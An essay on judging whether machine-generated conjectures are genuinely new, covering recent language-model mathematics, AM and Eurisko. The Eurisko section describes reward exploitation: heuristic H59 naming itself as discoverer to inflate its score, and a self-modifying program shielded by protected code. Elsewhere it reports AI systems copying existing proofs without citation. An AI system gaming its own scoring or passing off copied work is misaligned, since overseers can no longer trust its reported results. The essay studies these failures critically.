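# Measuring Genuine Novelty in Machine-Generated Conjectures and Hypotheses

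## What makes a machine's conjecture new?

A conjecture is a mathematical statement proposed as true but not yet proved. A hypothesis is a claim about the world that observation or experiment could count against. Computer programs have produced both since the 1970s. Early examples include AM, which proposed concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics, and BACON, which, as King recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), fitted equations to numerical data and recovered the forms of well-known scientific laws. Their successors are mostly language models and are far stronger. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists the landmarks of the past year, up to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026.

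The same list includes a "solved" problem whose solution had already appeared in an old competition paper. Builders of discovery programs have made this kind of mistake for fifty years, partly because people use the word "new" for several different claims.

### Generators, filters and evaluators

Most discovery programs have the same three parts. A generator (a program or a model) produces candidates. A filter or a score is used to discard most of them. An evaluator, which may be a proof, an experiment, a person or a literature search, is used to check the rest.

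Graffiti, a graph theory program, is a simple case. It generated statements about graphs (networks of points and lines) and searched a database of graphs for counterexamples. It could not prove statements, so those that survived were conjectures for people to work on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes the wider loop that such programs follow: choose a goal, attempt it under a time limit, learn from the outcome, then decide which results to keep. Interestingness measures, which are computable scores that rank conjectures by how much they deserve attention, are used in the last step.

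In the sciences, an experiment takes the place of the proof. Adam, a laboratory robot for yeast genetics, stored competing hypotheses in logical form and chose experiments to discriminate among them. It then ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis, according to King. Recent systems for mathematics use a second model as the evaluator. In Rethlas, which Liu describes, one agent writes a candidate proof and another, with no access to how the first arrived at it, reports errors and gaps. The process repeats until the report lists none.

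All of these evaluators test whether a candidate is right. None of them tests whether somebody already had it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code while only 38% reported any method of checking novelty. (Their two coders agreed less often about novelty than about released files, so the 38% is rough.)

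### New to the system, new to the world

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable, and new to the person who came up with it. An idea is historically creative, or H-creative, only if "so far as we know" nobody else has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep with someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is imaginative and P-creative, but it isn't H-creative because Shakespeare made the comparison first. For programs, the two terms correspond to "new to the system" and "new to the world".

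A conjecture that is new to the world is also new to the system that produced it, but one that is new to the system is often already known to others. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) cites programs that draw scientific generalizations "first discovered centuries ago" as examples that aim only at P-creativity, meaning novelty to the system itself. That is a respectable aim for someone studying how minds work, but it becomes a problem when someone presents a rediscovery as a contribution to science.

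Boden says we might well refuse the girl credit if an adult had been discussing the topic with her, encouraging non-literal comparisons and mentioning one or more of the key ideas. It is hard to check whether a language model had similar help, because it has read a large part of what people have written and a user may have steered it for hours.

Even whether an idea is new to the system depends on what counts as the same idea. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, had six models spend 100 rounds each improving a program that trains a small language model. In each round the model proposed a change, which was kept if it helped. A strict score counted a proposal as new if no earlier round had set the same variables to the same values. A loose score counted it as new only if no earlier round had changed the same variables, whatever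 the values. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on the strict score and 0.22 on the loose one, so the same run could be considered almost entirely original or mostly repetitive.

Their third score, called "H-Novelty" after Boden, counts a proposal as novel unless the model's written reasoning credits a specific outside source that supports the change. This differs from Boden's concept. The four models with readable reasoning scored between 0.85 and 0.94. A proposal that reused a published trick would count as novel if the model did not mention the source.

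### Why nobody can prove novelty

Newness is always relative to prior art, meaning earlier work, published or not, that already contains the claim. A claim is new relative to a body of work *K* if nothing in *K* contains it. If *K* is what the generator has received or produced so far, the claim is new to the system. If *K* is everything anyone has ever produced, the claim is new to the world. Adding work to *K* can stop a claim from being new but can't make one new. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* describes the two extremes. A system with access to all of mathematics has to go beyond it to find anything new, while a hypothetical "MathZero" would start from the foundations alone and rediscover the rest.

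A single document can therefore refute a claim of novelty, but no search can establish one. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Liu notes that one of them, number 397, turned out to be Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for its Olympiad team. For another, number 728, a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that no earlier solution had been found by the time of writing but that one can't be ruled out, which is the same caveat as Boden's "so far as we know".

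A solution to a problem listed as open is not necessarily new, because "open" means that the list's maintainers know of no solution. On October 31, 2025, the Erdős problems website listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke report finding published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Earlier work may also be unpublished. After OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work, according to Liu.

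An earlier document can contain a claim without stating it. Suppose an old theorem covers all even numbers and a machine proves the same thing for multiples of four. The machine's statement may not appear in any earlier document, but it adds nothing new. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a checking system that accounts for this. Its model judge (a language model that rates output) must label each earlier result as equivalent to the new one, more general, more specific, or different.

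### Novelty on its own is cheap

Here is a true statement that almost certainly nobody had written down before:

48,213,907,765,120,339,846 + 71,950,442,318,867,025,519 = 120,164,350,083,987,365,365

There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, and adding each pair gives a true statement of the form a + b = c. Even if people and computers had already recorded 10²⁴ of these sums, the chance that a randomly chosen one was among them would be less than one in a quadrillion. A program of a few lines can therefore keep printing true statements that are almost certainly new.

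Some empty results are harder to recognize. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a short script that produced an impressive-looking identity and had a machine verify it. The identity reduces to 1 + 1 = 2. Its left side adds two terms that each equal 1. The first is Γ(½)² divided by π, where Γ is the Gamma function and Γ(½)² equals π. The second is the product of *e*^(*i*π) + 2, φ² − φ and −2ζ(0), where φ is the golden ratio, ζ is the Riemann zeta function and each factor equals 1. The right side raises *e* to the power 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which equals the natural logarithm of 2, so the right side is 2.

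Boden observed that programs can combine ideas in new ways "until kingdom come", and that the hard part is pruning the output so that many of the combinations are interesting. Li and colleagues later proved a formal version of this for mathematics. In their model, a generator can query a perfect proof checker about any statement and is given examples of valuable mathematics from the literature. The checker catches every falsehood, but it returns the same result for a trivial truth as for a great theorem, so once the generator knows which statements are valid, further queries provide no information about value.

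### Five properties that come apart

When someone announces that a machine has discovered something, the announcement usually bundles five claims together. Each can hold while the other four fail.

| Property | Question to ask | An output with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| New | Has anyone produced it before? | A wrong total for two random 20-digit numbers, which the user made up and the program repeats |
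| Correct | Is it true? | "1 + 1 = 2", repeated from the user's prompt |
| Non-trivial | Does settling it take real work? | Euler's old conjecture about sums of powers, repeated from the prompt |
| Important | Does much depend on whether it holds? | "Doctors' unwashed hands do not spread childbed fever", repeated from the prompt |
| Found by the machine | Did the deciding ideas come from the generator? | "1 + 1 = 3", from a program running unattended |

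Euler's conjecture is false, but it was hardly trivial, since it stood for two centuries before anyone found a counterexample. Repeating it today helps nobody. The claim about unwashed hands is also old and false, and anyone who has heard of germs can reject it at once, but lives depended on it.

A machine's output is trivial if it is a true statement that follows immediately from what people already know or from a misreading of the question.

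Real cases are mixtures, and Erdős problem 728 shows how much work it takes to separate the parts. The problem asks how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, and the AI proof shows that it can grow like the logarithm of *n*. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check established correctness only for the statement in the Lean file. The problem was worded vaguely on the website, and participants in the site's forum agreed that the first version, on January 4, had answered only part of the intended question. A proof of the full version followed two days later.

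Some participants then believed that the second attempt had relied on a human's mathematical observation. Kevin Barreto, who ran the systems, explained that it had not, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched that the systems had produced the result autonomously. Barreto had still chosen the problem and asked the model whether its argument would extend to the fuller version. The number theorist Carl Pomerance replied that a similar result should follow from modifying an argument he had already published, and then wrote up the extension. The proof was new as far as anyone could tell, but fairly close to existing work.

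A conjecture's importance is hard to judge. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, had been forgotten until a website popularised them, and needed only simple modifications of well-known techniques. Its own list is meant to represent the open Erdős problems that seem hardest and most interesting, but it acknowledges that every mathematician would choose a different list.

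A conjecture's fame is also a poor guide to the importance of a result about it. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude found a three-dimensional counterexample to the famous Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample does not settle.

Who found a result is a somewhat separate question. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) argues that a theorem's primary mathematical value should not depend on whether its authors used pencil and paper or an AI system. That is persuasive for theorems, but a claim about the machine does depend on who did the work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* points out that a sceptic can credit joint discoveries to the humans and treat the AI as their tool. Answering that sceptic requires a record of what the humans supplied, including the choice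 of problem and any hints.

### New statement, new proof, new method

In mathematics, it also matters whether the statement, the proof or the method is new. A new statement is a claim that nobody had made before. A new proof is a different argument, possibly for an old statement. A new method is a way of arguing that others can use elsewhere.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, so the November result is new in its proof and in its method, which Liu reports also extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Pharos, a system of cooperating agents, took 20 hours to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry, which mathematicians had already proved. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI used tools from algebraic number theory to refute Erdős's conjecture that, among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than *n*.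 According to Liu, many mathematicians think the result worthy of a top journal because its method is novel.

A new statement can have a proof that is close to a copy of an existing one. This happened in the second round of First Proof, a test in which mathematicians pose research problems they have not published. Porto reports that the AI systems solved several of the problems by translating an existing proof line by line, down to its notation, without citing it.

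Researchers can use a search engine to look for an earlier version of a statement. Comparing proofs requires a reader who knows the neighbouring results, and recognising an old method in a new setting may require someone from another field. The form of a result can make this comparison harder. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. It is much easier for a computer to check the correctness of a proof in this form than for a person to find the new idea in it.

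### What depends on the verdict

In an automated research loop, a novelty check often determines which ideas are tested experimentally. A check that passes old ideas wastes computing time, and one that rejects new ideas loses them, usually without anyone noticing. Expert time is even scarcer than computing time. Liu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts drawn from about 4,000 attempted problems, about half of them unverified, and someone has to decide which to read. Even before that release, according to Sawhney and Sellke, poor records had led mathematicians to put real effort into Erdős problems that others had already solved.

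*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* warns that results of this kind can also affect hiring, fellowships and grants. Anyone who says that AI now makes its own discoveries needs to show that the results are new to the world and came from the machine, and a proof checker's approval doesn't establish either point.

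## What did AM discover, and what did its author supply?

AM was Douglas Lenat's doctoral project in computer science at Stanford. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that began with elementary set theory, had no information about numbers or proof, and went on to define natural numbers, multiplication and primes. It also conjectured that every whole number above 1 has a unique prime factorization. Lenat acknowledged that almost all of this was rediscovery. The debate since then has been about how much the program found and how much came from Lenat, who wrote its rules and read its printouts.

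### How AM worked

AM stored mathematics as concepts, which were data structures with about 25 slots, such as "definition", "examples", "generalizations" and "worth". Most slots were blank at the start. Lenat supplied 115 concepts, mainly kinds of collections and operations on them. One kind of collection was the bag, which is like a set but can hold the same item more than once, so (A A B) is a bag of three items.

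AM worked only by picking a slot and filling it in or checking it, using about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. If some but not most examples of a concept X were also examples of Y, one rule created a new concept for the overlap. If examples of X were rare, another rule proposed a looser version of X.

The heuristics put tasks on an agenda, with reasons attached, and AM always ran the task with the highest priority. Up to scaling, the formula was

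priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

Each *R* is the score of one reason, from 0 to 1,000. *A*, *F* and *C* are the worths of the type of action, the slot and the concept. Three reasons scoring 100, 100 and 200 combine to about 245 rather than 400, so several weak reasons together did not count for much. A concept's worth rose when AM found an unexpected regularity involving it and otherwise slowly fell. Lenat used AM's "excitement" to mean a priority of 700 or more.

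These scores were an early measure of interestingness, made up of small judgments that reflected Lenat's own taste. His tests showed that the ranking mattered but the exact numbers did not. When AM chose at random among the top 20 tasks, major discoveries took about three times as much computing. When it chose from the whole agenda and all concepts started with equal worth, it slowed down at least a hundredfold.

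Removing a single starting concept did more damage. Without equality, AM never reached numbers. But when Lenat once added points, lines, angles and triangles without writing new heuristics, AM arrived at congruent and similar triangles, which is decent evidence that he had not written the heuristics for arithmetic alone.

### From equal lists to Goldbach's conjecture

How AM arrived at the concept of number shows why equality was so important. The task numbers below come from a run that Lenat calls perhaps the best overall.

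In task 41, AM looked for examples of equal objects by trying random pairs. It found very few, which triggered the rule about looser versions. A definition of equality for lists checks that the first elements are equal and then applies the same test to the remainders. Deleting the check on the first elements leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, while deleting the check on the remainders leaves a test of whether they have equal first elements. AM produced both variants in task 42, along with some useless ones.

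Task 44 used a starting concept called CANONIZE. Given a strict test and a looser one, it looks for a function *f* that turns the looser test into the strict one:

Same-size(*x*, *y*) holds exactly when Equal(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) holds.

AM built a function that replaces every element of a collection with the symbol T. Both (A B C) and (D E F) become (T T T), so two collections of the same size become equal. AM then made a concept of all the bags that contain only T's, and Lenat named it "Numbers".

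Haase (1987) argues in *Discovery Systems* that much of the apparent discovery came from this name. AM had a particular bag, (T T T), and Lenat himself made the link between that bag and the class of all three-element collections.

AM next used what Haase calls the domain restriction heuristic. If an operation works on a class of objects and part of that class looks interesting, AM defines a version of the operation for that part alone. Bag-union combines the contents of two bags. When it is restricted to bags of T's, it becomes addition. For example, it combines (T T) and (T T T) into (T T T T T), which represents 2 + 3 = 5. Restricting bag-difference in the same way gives subtraction.

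AM reached multiplication by several routes and then inverted it. For each number, the inverse lists all the bags of numbers above 1 that multiply to it. For 12, these are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). AM merged the members of each number's bags, which led it to divisors, and a rule about extreme cases then led it to look at numbers with very few divisors.

Lenat prints this stage in more detail from another run. AM found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM raised the interestingness of "Numbers-with-2-divisors" from 100 to 600, and the user typed in the name "Primes".

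AM reached Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had known since the eighteenth century, by treating addition in the same way. It listed the pairs of primes that add up to each number and collected the numbers with at least one such pair. Every even number it tested was among them except 0 and 2. AM printed the conjecture with a warning that it would be "cute but useless". That judgment was in a sense Lenat's, because he had written a rule that favored conjectures connecting primes with multiplication or division.

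Haase describes this part differently, saying that AM restricted addition to primes and found that the results were exactly the even numbers. That can't be literally right, since 2 + 3 = 5. The thesis is also the first-hand record.

The thesis, however, also states Goldbach's conjecture loosely. In the summary of the best run, AM finds that every even number is the sum of a bag of primes, and the user names this "Goldbach's conjecture". Read literally, the statement is trivial, because every even number is a sum of 2's. A footnote suggests that Lenat meant pairs of primes, but a reader who sees only the name would probably not think to check which statement AM found.

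The same summary records other contributions from the user:

| Task | What AM had | What the user added |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Bags containing only T's | The name "Numbers" |
| 137 | A very slow way to find square roots | A better algorithm |
| 142 | A slow way to list factorizations | A better algorithm |
| 144 | The merged members of those factorizations | The name "Divisors" |
| 146 | A slow way to find divisors | A better algorithm |
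| 149 | Numbers with exactly two divisors | The name "Primes" |
| 181 | One prime factorization for every number tested | The name "unique factorization theorem" |

Lenat states that all the discoveries in the thesis come from "totally unguided runs". That may fairly describe who chose the tasks, but three of the entries the user typed are working procedures.

### Numbers with many divisors

AM also examined the opposite extreme from primes, numbers with unusually many divisors. Its definition picks out every number that has more divisors than any smaller number. The first ten are:

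| Number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Factorization | – | 2 | 2² | 2·3 | 2²·3 | 2³·3 | 2²·3² | 2⁴·3 | 2²·3·5 | 2³·3·5 |

An appendix to the thesis, *Maximally-Divisible Numbers* (1976), separates what AM did from what Lenat did. AM defined the set, found several members and factored them into primes. The appendix then reports, in the passive voice, that "a rough kind of regularity was noticed". In the main text, Lenat credits AM with noticing it. In the next paragraph of the appendix, Lenat notices the general pattern, that the exponents start large and shrink.

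The theory was human work. Lenat developed it with help from Randall Davis, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who sat on the thesis committee, supplied a proof of the central relation. A number of the form 2^*a* · 3^*b* · 5^*c* … has (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)(*c* + 1) … divisors. To find the smallest number with a given count of divisors, one can hold that product fixed, allow fractional exponents and minimize the logarithm of the number. The minimum occurs when

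(*a* + 1) log 2 = (*b* + 1) log 3 = (*c* + 1) log 5 = …

AM had no concept of a logarithm, or even a usable one of exponents, so it could not have stated this.

Lenat then guessed that rounding these ideal exponents to whole numbers always gives a member of the set, and that every member arises this way. For 1,344 divisors, the ideal exponents are 5.9, 3.3, 2.0, 1.4, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. They round to 6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 735,134,400, the smallest number with that many divisors. He called the guess "AM's conjecture" and described it as the only interesting and previously unknown mathematics that AM had directly motivated. He reported that an exhaustive search had confirmed it for all counts below 1,500, with the number 4 as the sole exception.

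The conjecture is false, and the counterexample is 36, in the table above. Rounding gives 36, or 2²·3², only if the exponent of 3 is at least 1.5, but the relation then makes the exponent of 2 at least 2.96, which rounds to 3 instead of 2.

The definition of the set was not new either, as the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published it in 1915 under the name "highly composite numbers", together with an approximate form of the relation between the exponents. Lenat learned of this only after AM had produced the definition and he had worked on the theory himself, and he reported it in the appendix.

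The episode still counts in AM's favor. Lenat thought these numbers were a waste of time and was unhappy that AM kept returning to them. He counted an idea as new only if neither the author nor the user had known it beforehand, because otherwise the heuristics or the user's guidance might encode a path to it. By that test, the definition was new to the system when AM found it.

Later descriptions were less careful. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) lists among AM's main successes "a new result in number theory" about numbers with very many divisors. Lenat may have meant the definition, which Ramanujan had first, or the rounding rule, which was wrong and which people had proposed.

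The thesis names one other idea as totally new. The idea is that any angle up to 180° is within one degree of a sum of two angles that each measure 0°, 1° or a prime number of degrees. This is trivial because every angle is within one degree of an even number of degrees, and anyone can check by hand that each even number up to 180 is a sum of two numbers that are 0, 1 or prime.

### Ritchie and Hanna's objections

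Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as a case study in the methodology of artificial intelligence. They complained that researchers in the field were building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory the programs embodied, which left others nothing stable to build on. They wrote that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure.

Much of their case concerned the gap between the published rules and the running program. The thesis describes a simple loop in which AM takes the top task, gathers the relevant rules and executes them. Some of the printed rules don't fit this loop. For example, a condition such as "After trying to…" makes sense only if the program keeps track of what other rules have already done. The thesis also mentions programming "hacks" without describing them.

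Lenat drafted an answer in October 1982, before the critique appeared in print. He agreed with its moral and admitted some sloppiness. He wrote that AM kept a detailed trace of its work on each task and ran the relevant rules twice, which explained the odd conditions. The thesis appendix prints 242 heuristics, but the code had about 150 blocks, some very large, because he had often programmed several cooperating rules as one block. He maintained that the control loop was as he had described it and that the undocumented complexity was inside the rules.

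If that is right, it answers the objection about the control loop, but it also means the more important objection, about the rules, is correct. The thesis was meant to show that a few hundred general heuristics are enough to guide discovery. A reader who cannot see what is inside a large block of code cannot tell whether it contains general advice or a series of steps that lead to a result the programmer wanted.

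The answer also doesn't settle how much the user contributed. A fuller description of the rules would not show whether a user who had never heard of prime numbers would have picked "Numbers-with-2-divisors" out of the printout.

### Why small changes to LISP worked

Lenat wrote in his draft that the obscure passages were central to how AM worked, because they dealt with writing and testing tiny programs in LISP, the language in which he had built it. He developed the point with his colleague Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. The paper, printed directly after the critique in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives what amounts to a new explanation of AM's success.

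The thesis had credited AM's success to its heuristics, but in the later explanation, the representation of the concepts is crucial. LISP is close to mathematics, and a few lines of it can define an elementary concept. In most programming a random deletion breaks something, but a small change to such a short definition often produces another meaningful concept. For example, deleting one of the two checks in the definition of equality gives "same length", and deleting the other gives "begins alike".

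This explains how such simple rules could get so far. It may also explain why AM stalled. Lenat attributed the stall to a fixed stock of heuristics that grew less useful as the concepts moved away from set theory. But later concepts also had longer definitions, built in layers on earlier ones, and a random change to a long definition is presumably less likely to make sense.

However, this explanation came after the fact. A proper test would make the same kinds of changes to short definitions in LISP and in a less suitable language, then compare how many of the results mathematicians recognize. Building AM's successor, Eurisko, provided some support for the explanation, since small changes to heuristics did not usually produce anything meaningful until Lenat designed a new language for them.

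The explanation also gives AM's rules less of the credit. If elementary mathematics is only a few edits from short LISP programs, the choice of LISP accounts for part of the discovery. Lenat and Brown themselves ask "where the meaning really resides" in concepts a program has found, which is close to Haase's point about bags of T's.

### Rebuilding the program

Ken Haase, at MIT, partly reimplemented AM and Eurisko in a program called CYRANO. From this work he concluded that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts as inputs to the same operations that produced them, which he calls closing the cycle of discovery. This requirement is not obvious from the published descriptions.

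CANONIZE did not meet that requirement. It could recognize only a few ways of grouping lists, which Lenat had fixed in advance, and the bags of T's it produced had no structure for it to work on. According to Haase, AM used CANONIZE only once, to get from bags to numbers.

Lenat writes in his thesis that he had not considered it fair to include guidance that could work in only one situation. He may well have intended CANONIZE to be general, but as built it served a single discovery, on which most of AM's celebrated results depended.

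CYRANO replaced it with an operation that creates the groups themselves, such as the class of all lists with five elements, so that further grouping is possible. In 1987 Haase could not yet report whether this led to better discoveries or how CYRANO should discard the poor ones. His work therefore explains part of AM's behavior but does not independently reproduce its results.

The original code was out of public view for decades. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* is a first-hand account of finding it in November 2023 in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Stanford's library also holds a December 1975 printout, *AM coding in Interlisp* (Lenat, 1975). Anyone can now use the code to count the separate rules, look for ones that apply to a single concept, and find where the program prompted its user for help.

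The recovered files may not match the runs in the thesis. They date from around 1977, one is much newer than the others, and Lenat recalled that some of the rules had moved from month to month. Even a perfect match would show only what the program did, and the names came from its user.

### What the evaluation lacked

Lenat counted some of AM's failures. Of about 200 new concepts, he judged 130 acceptable, in that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those significant. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers". He estimated that there were two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of stupid misdirection.

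Lenat was evaluating his own program, though, and he gives no comparable count of false or trivial conjectures across all his runs. The detailed summary covers a run he chose because it was good, and he cut the dull stretches from the printed excerpt. His later figures are also more favorable to AM. In the thesis, 300 is the total number of concepts at the end of a run, including the 115 he had put in. The 1979 draft credits AM with about 300 new concepts, half of them well known in mathematics.

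Nobody but Lenat graded AM's output. He noted that others could rate it, just as the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had sent other psychiatrists transcripts of PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, but he did not arrange this. A blind version would have given mathematicians AM's concepts under neutral labels, mixed with concepts written by students and concepts generated by random combination. Without the labels "Primes" and "Goldbach's conjecture", the mathematicians would have had to judge each concept's value from its definition alone.

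Lenat did not search the literature before he developed the theory of numbers with many divisors. Someone later directed him to Ramanujan, whose paper on the subject had been in print since 1915 and whose collected papers since 1927.

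## How did Eurisko exploit its own scoring, and do later systems do the same?

Lenat thought AM stalled because its set of heuristics was fixed, so he designed its successor, Eurisko, to write new ones and rate them by their results. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that one of the first heuristics the program wrote rose almost to the top of the rating scale without contributing to any discovery.

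This is reward exploitation, which means raising a score without doing what its designer wanted it to measure. Today's programs that search for mathematical and scientific results often do the same, and some of the fixes resemble Lenat's.

### Heuristics that work on heuristics

Eurisko stored its knowledge, including its heuristics, in units that had slots, as AM's concepts did. Lenat split each heuristic into many small slots for its conditions, actions and past performance, which cut the typical code in a slot from about 60 lines to three. Any heuristic could examine, copy or change any other.

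Units had ratings from 0 to 1,000, which Lenat called Worth. The energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had two ratings. Its value as a weapon fell from 500 to 100 because simulated ships with thick armor were immune to it. Its value to Eurisko's research fell from 500 to 400 after the program searched for analogies with other weapons and found little. Heuristics gained or lost Worth in a similar way, and Eurisko chose those with higher Worth when other considerations were equal.

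Lenat gives an example of the process working as he intended. The heuristic H12 had succeeded many times, which triggered another heuristic that recommended generalizing successful operations. Eurisko copied H12 and replaced an AND in its preliminary test with an OR. The copy passed the test much more often but was relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as "never replace AND with OR in a condition." Most of these were too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and kept records. Two survived, one in modified form.

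### How H59 reached 999

The heuristic that went wrong, H59, quickly attained a Worth close to the maximum, which Lenat gives as 999. He and his colleagues were excited and looked at its code, but could not see what was so good about it. They found out only by monitoring it as it ran.

Each unit in Eurisko had a slot for the person or heuristic that created it. A heuristic called H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced a conjecture with a high Worth. Eurisko then gave H59 part of the credit, which raised H59's Worth.

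Lenat does not give the formula for credit, so the table below uses an invented one. Heuristics A and B find all the conjectures. Every listed discoverer gains 100 points for a conjecture with a Worth of at least 700 and loses 50 for one below 400, and no heuristic can exceed 999.

| Conjecture | Its Worth | Found by | Listed discoverers | A | B | H59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 500 | 500 | 500 |
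| 1 | 800 | A | A, H59 | 600 | 500 | 600 |
| 2 | 300 | B | B | 600 | 450 | 600 |
| 3 | 750 | B | B, H59 | 600 | 550 | 700 |
| 4 | 350 | A | A | 550 | 550 | 700 |
| 5 | 900 | A | A, H59 | 650 | 550 | 800 |
| 6 | 850 | B | B, H59 | 650 | 650 | 900 |
| 7 | 800 | A | A, H59 | 750 | 650 | 999 |

H59 overtakes both of the others because it shares in all the successes and none of the failures. Without it, the program would still produce the same seven conjectures. The Worth score could not reveal this because it recorded which heuristics were named on a conjecture, not whether the conjecture would have appeared without them.

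The journalist George Johnson interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) and wrote that the heuristic "had learned how to cheat", though this required no intention. Eurisko kept producing variants of its heuristics and favored those with a high Worth, so a variant that raised its own Worth by any means would tend to survive.

Lenat found this kind of problem particularly hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code. If he had added a check that removed false names from the list of discoverers, a later variant that disabled the check would have gained Worth, and Eurisko would have favored it. Lenat eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

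He describes this layer only briefly. To stop H59, the layer would have had to control the record of who discovered what, because H59 left the formula unchanged and gave it a false name as input.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) handles authorship in roughly this way. Its system lets a language model run its own search for better programs. The model can declare which earlier programs it built on, but the server stores this as a claim and separately uses the session log to record which programs the model actually retrieved.

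Eurisko also produced a heuristic that called for eliminating all machine-made heuristics. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Lenat says that, luckily, it was one of the first Eurisko eliminated, which solved the problem. Nothing guaranteed that order. If it had come last, the program would have lost everything it had learned about how to make discoveries.

A milder problem arose when Lenat had Eurisko study LISP, including some of its own code. One of its heuristics was to replace a function with a faster one that could "often" do the same job. Eurisko began to substitute EQ, a fast test of whether two items are the same object, for EQUAL, a slower test of whether they have the same contents. This saved time but sometimes gave the wrong answer. Comparing the two functions also exposed a bug that made EQUAL needlessly slow in that version of LISP.

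### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success also depended on loopholes. In the war game Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 design parameters and a fleet could include up to 100 ships, so nobody could search all the legal fleets. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, from types of weapon to the idea of a game. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them (about 10,000, according to Johnson), and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

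The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that the best fleet was about 20 giant ships, and most players brought something similar. Eurisko started from such a fleet and ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missile weapons. In a typical tournament battle, this fleet lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about five, which left 81 against 15. After five exchanges the enemy had no ships left. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in July 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and a very different fleet won in 1982.

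Several features of the first fleet made sense only under the game's rules:

- A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.
- Most ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat. Its purpose was to absorb damage under the game's unrealistic scheme for assigning hits.
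- One tiny, agile ship was practically impossible to hit. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the front line while all the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could then start again. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed this out to his opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

The organizers banned repairs for the following year. After the second win, according to Johnson, they told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, and he stopped competing.

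Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights". He did not think this was bad in itself, because the goal was to win the tournament. That seems right, since the task was only to win under the rules, and the score measured exactly that. If a navy had used Traveller to plan real ships, the crew of 101 would have been reward exploitation.

Lenat's share of the win is harder to judge. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and he thought neither could have won alone. But he also wrote that the program had produced all the innovative designs and design rules. Both statements can be true if he contributed mostly by removing bad heuristics.

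Still, Lenat was part of the scoring because he rewarded some heuristics and deleted others, and he doesn't report how many he deleted. A run without him would have shown how far the program could get by itself. But nobody on the project had played the game, or seen anyone play it, before the first tournament, so they are unlikely to have given the program a hidden winning strategy.

### Five hundred hours of mathematics

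Lenat also gave Eurisko the set theory concepts that AM had started with, and later some number theory. The program then had about 200 mathematical concepts. In roughly 500 hours it considered another thousand, of which 200 were interesting "in the program's judgment, and later confirmed by human inspection". These included 11 new heuristics and seven new types of slot.

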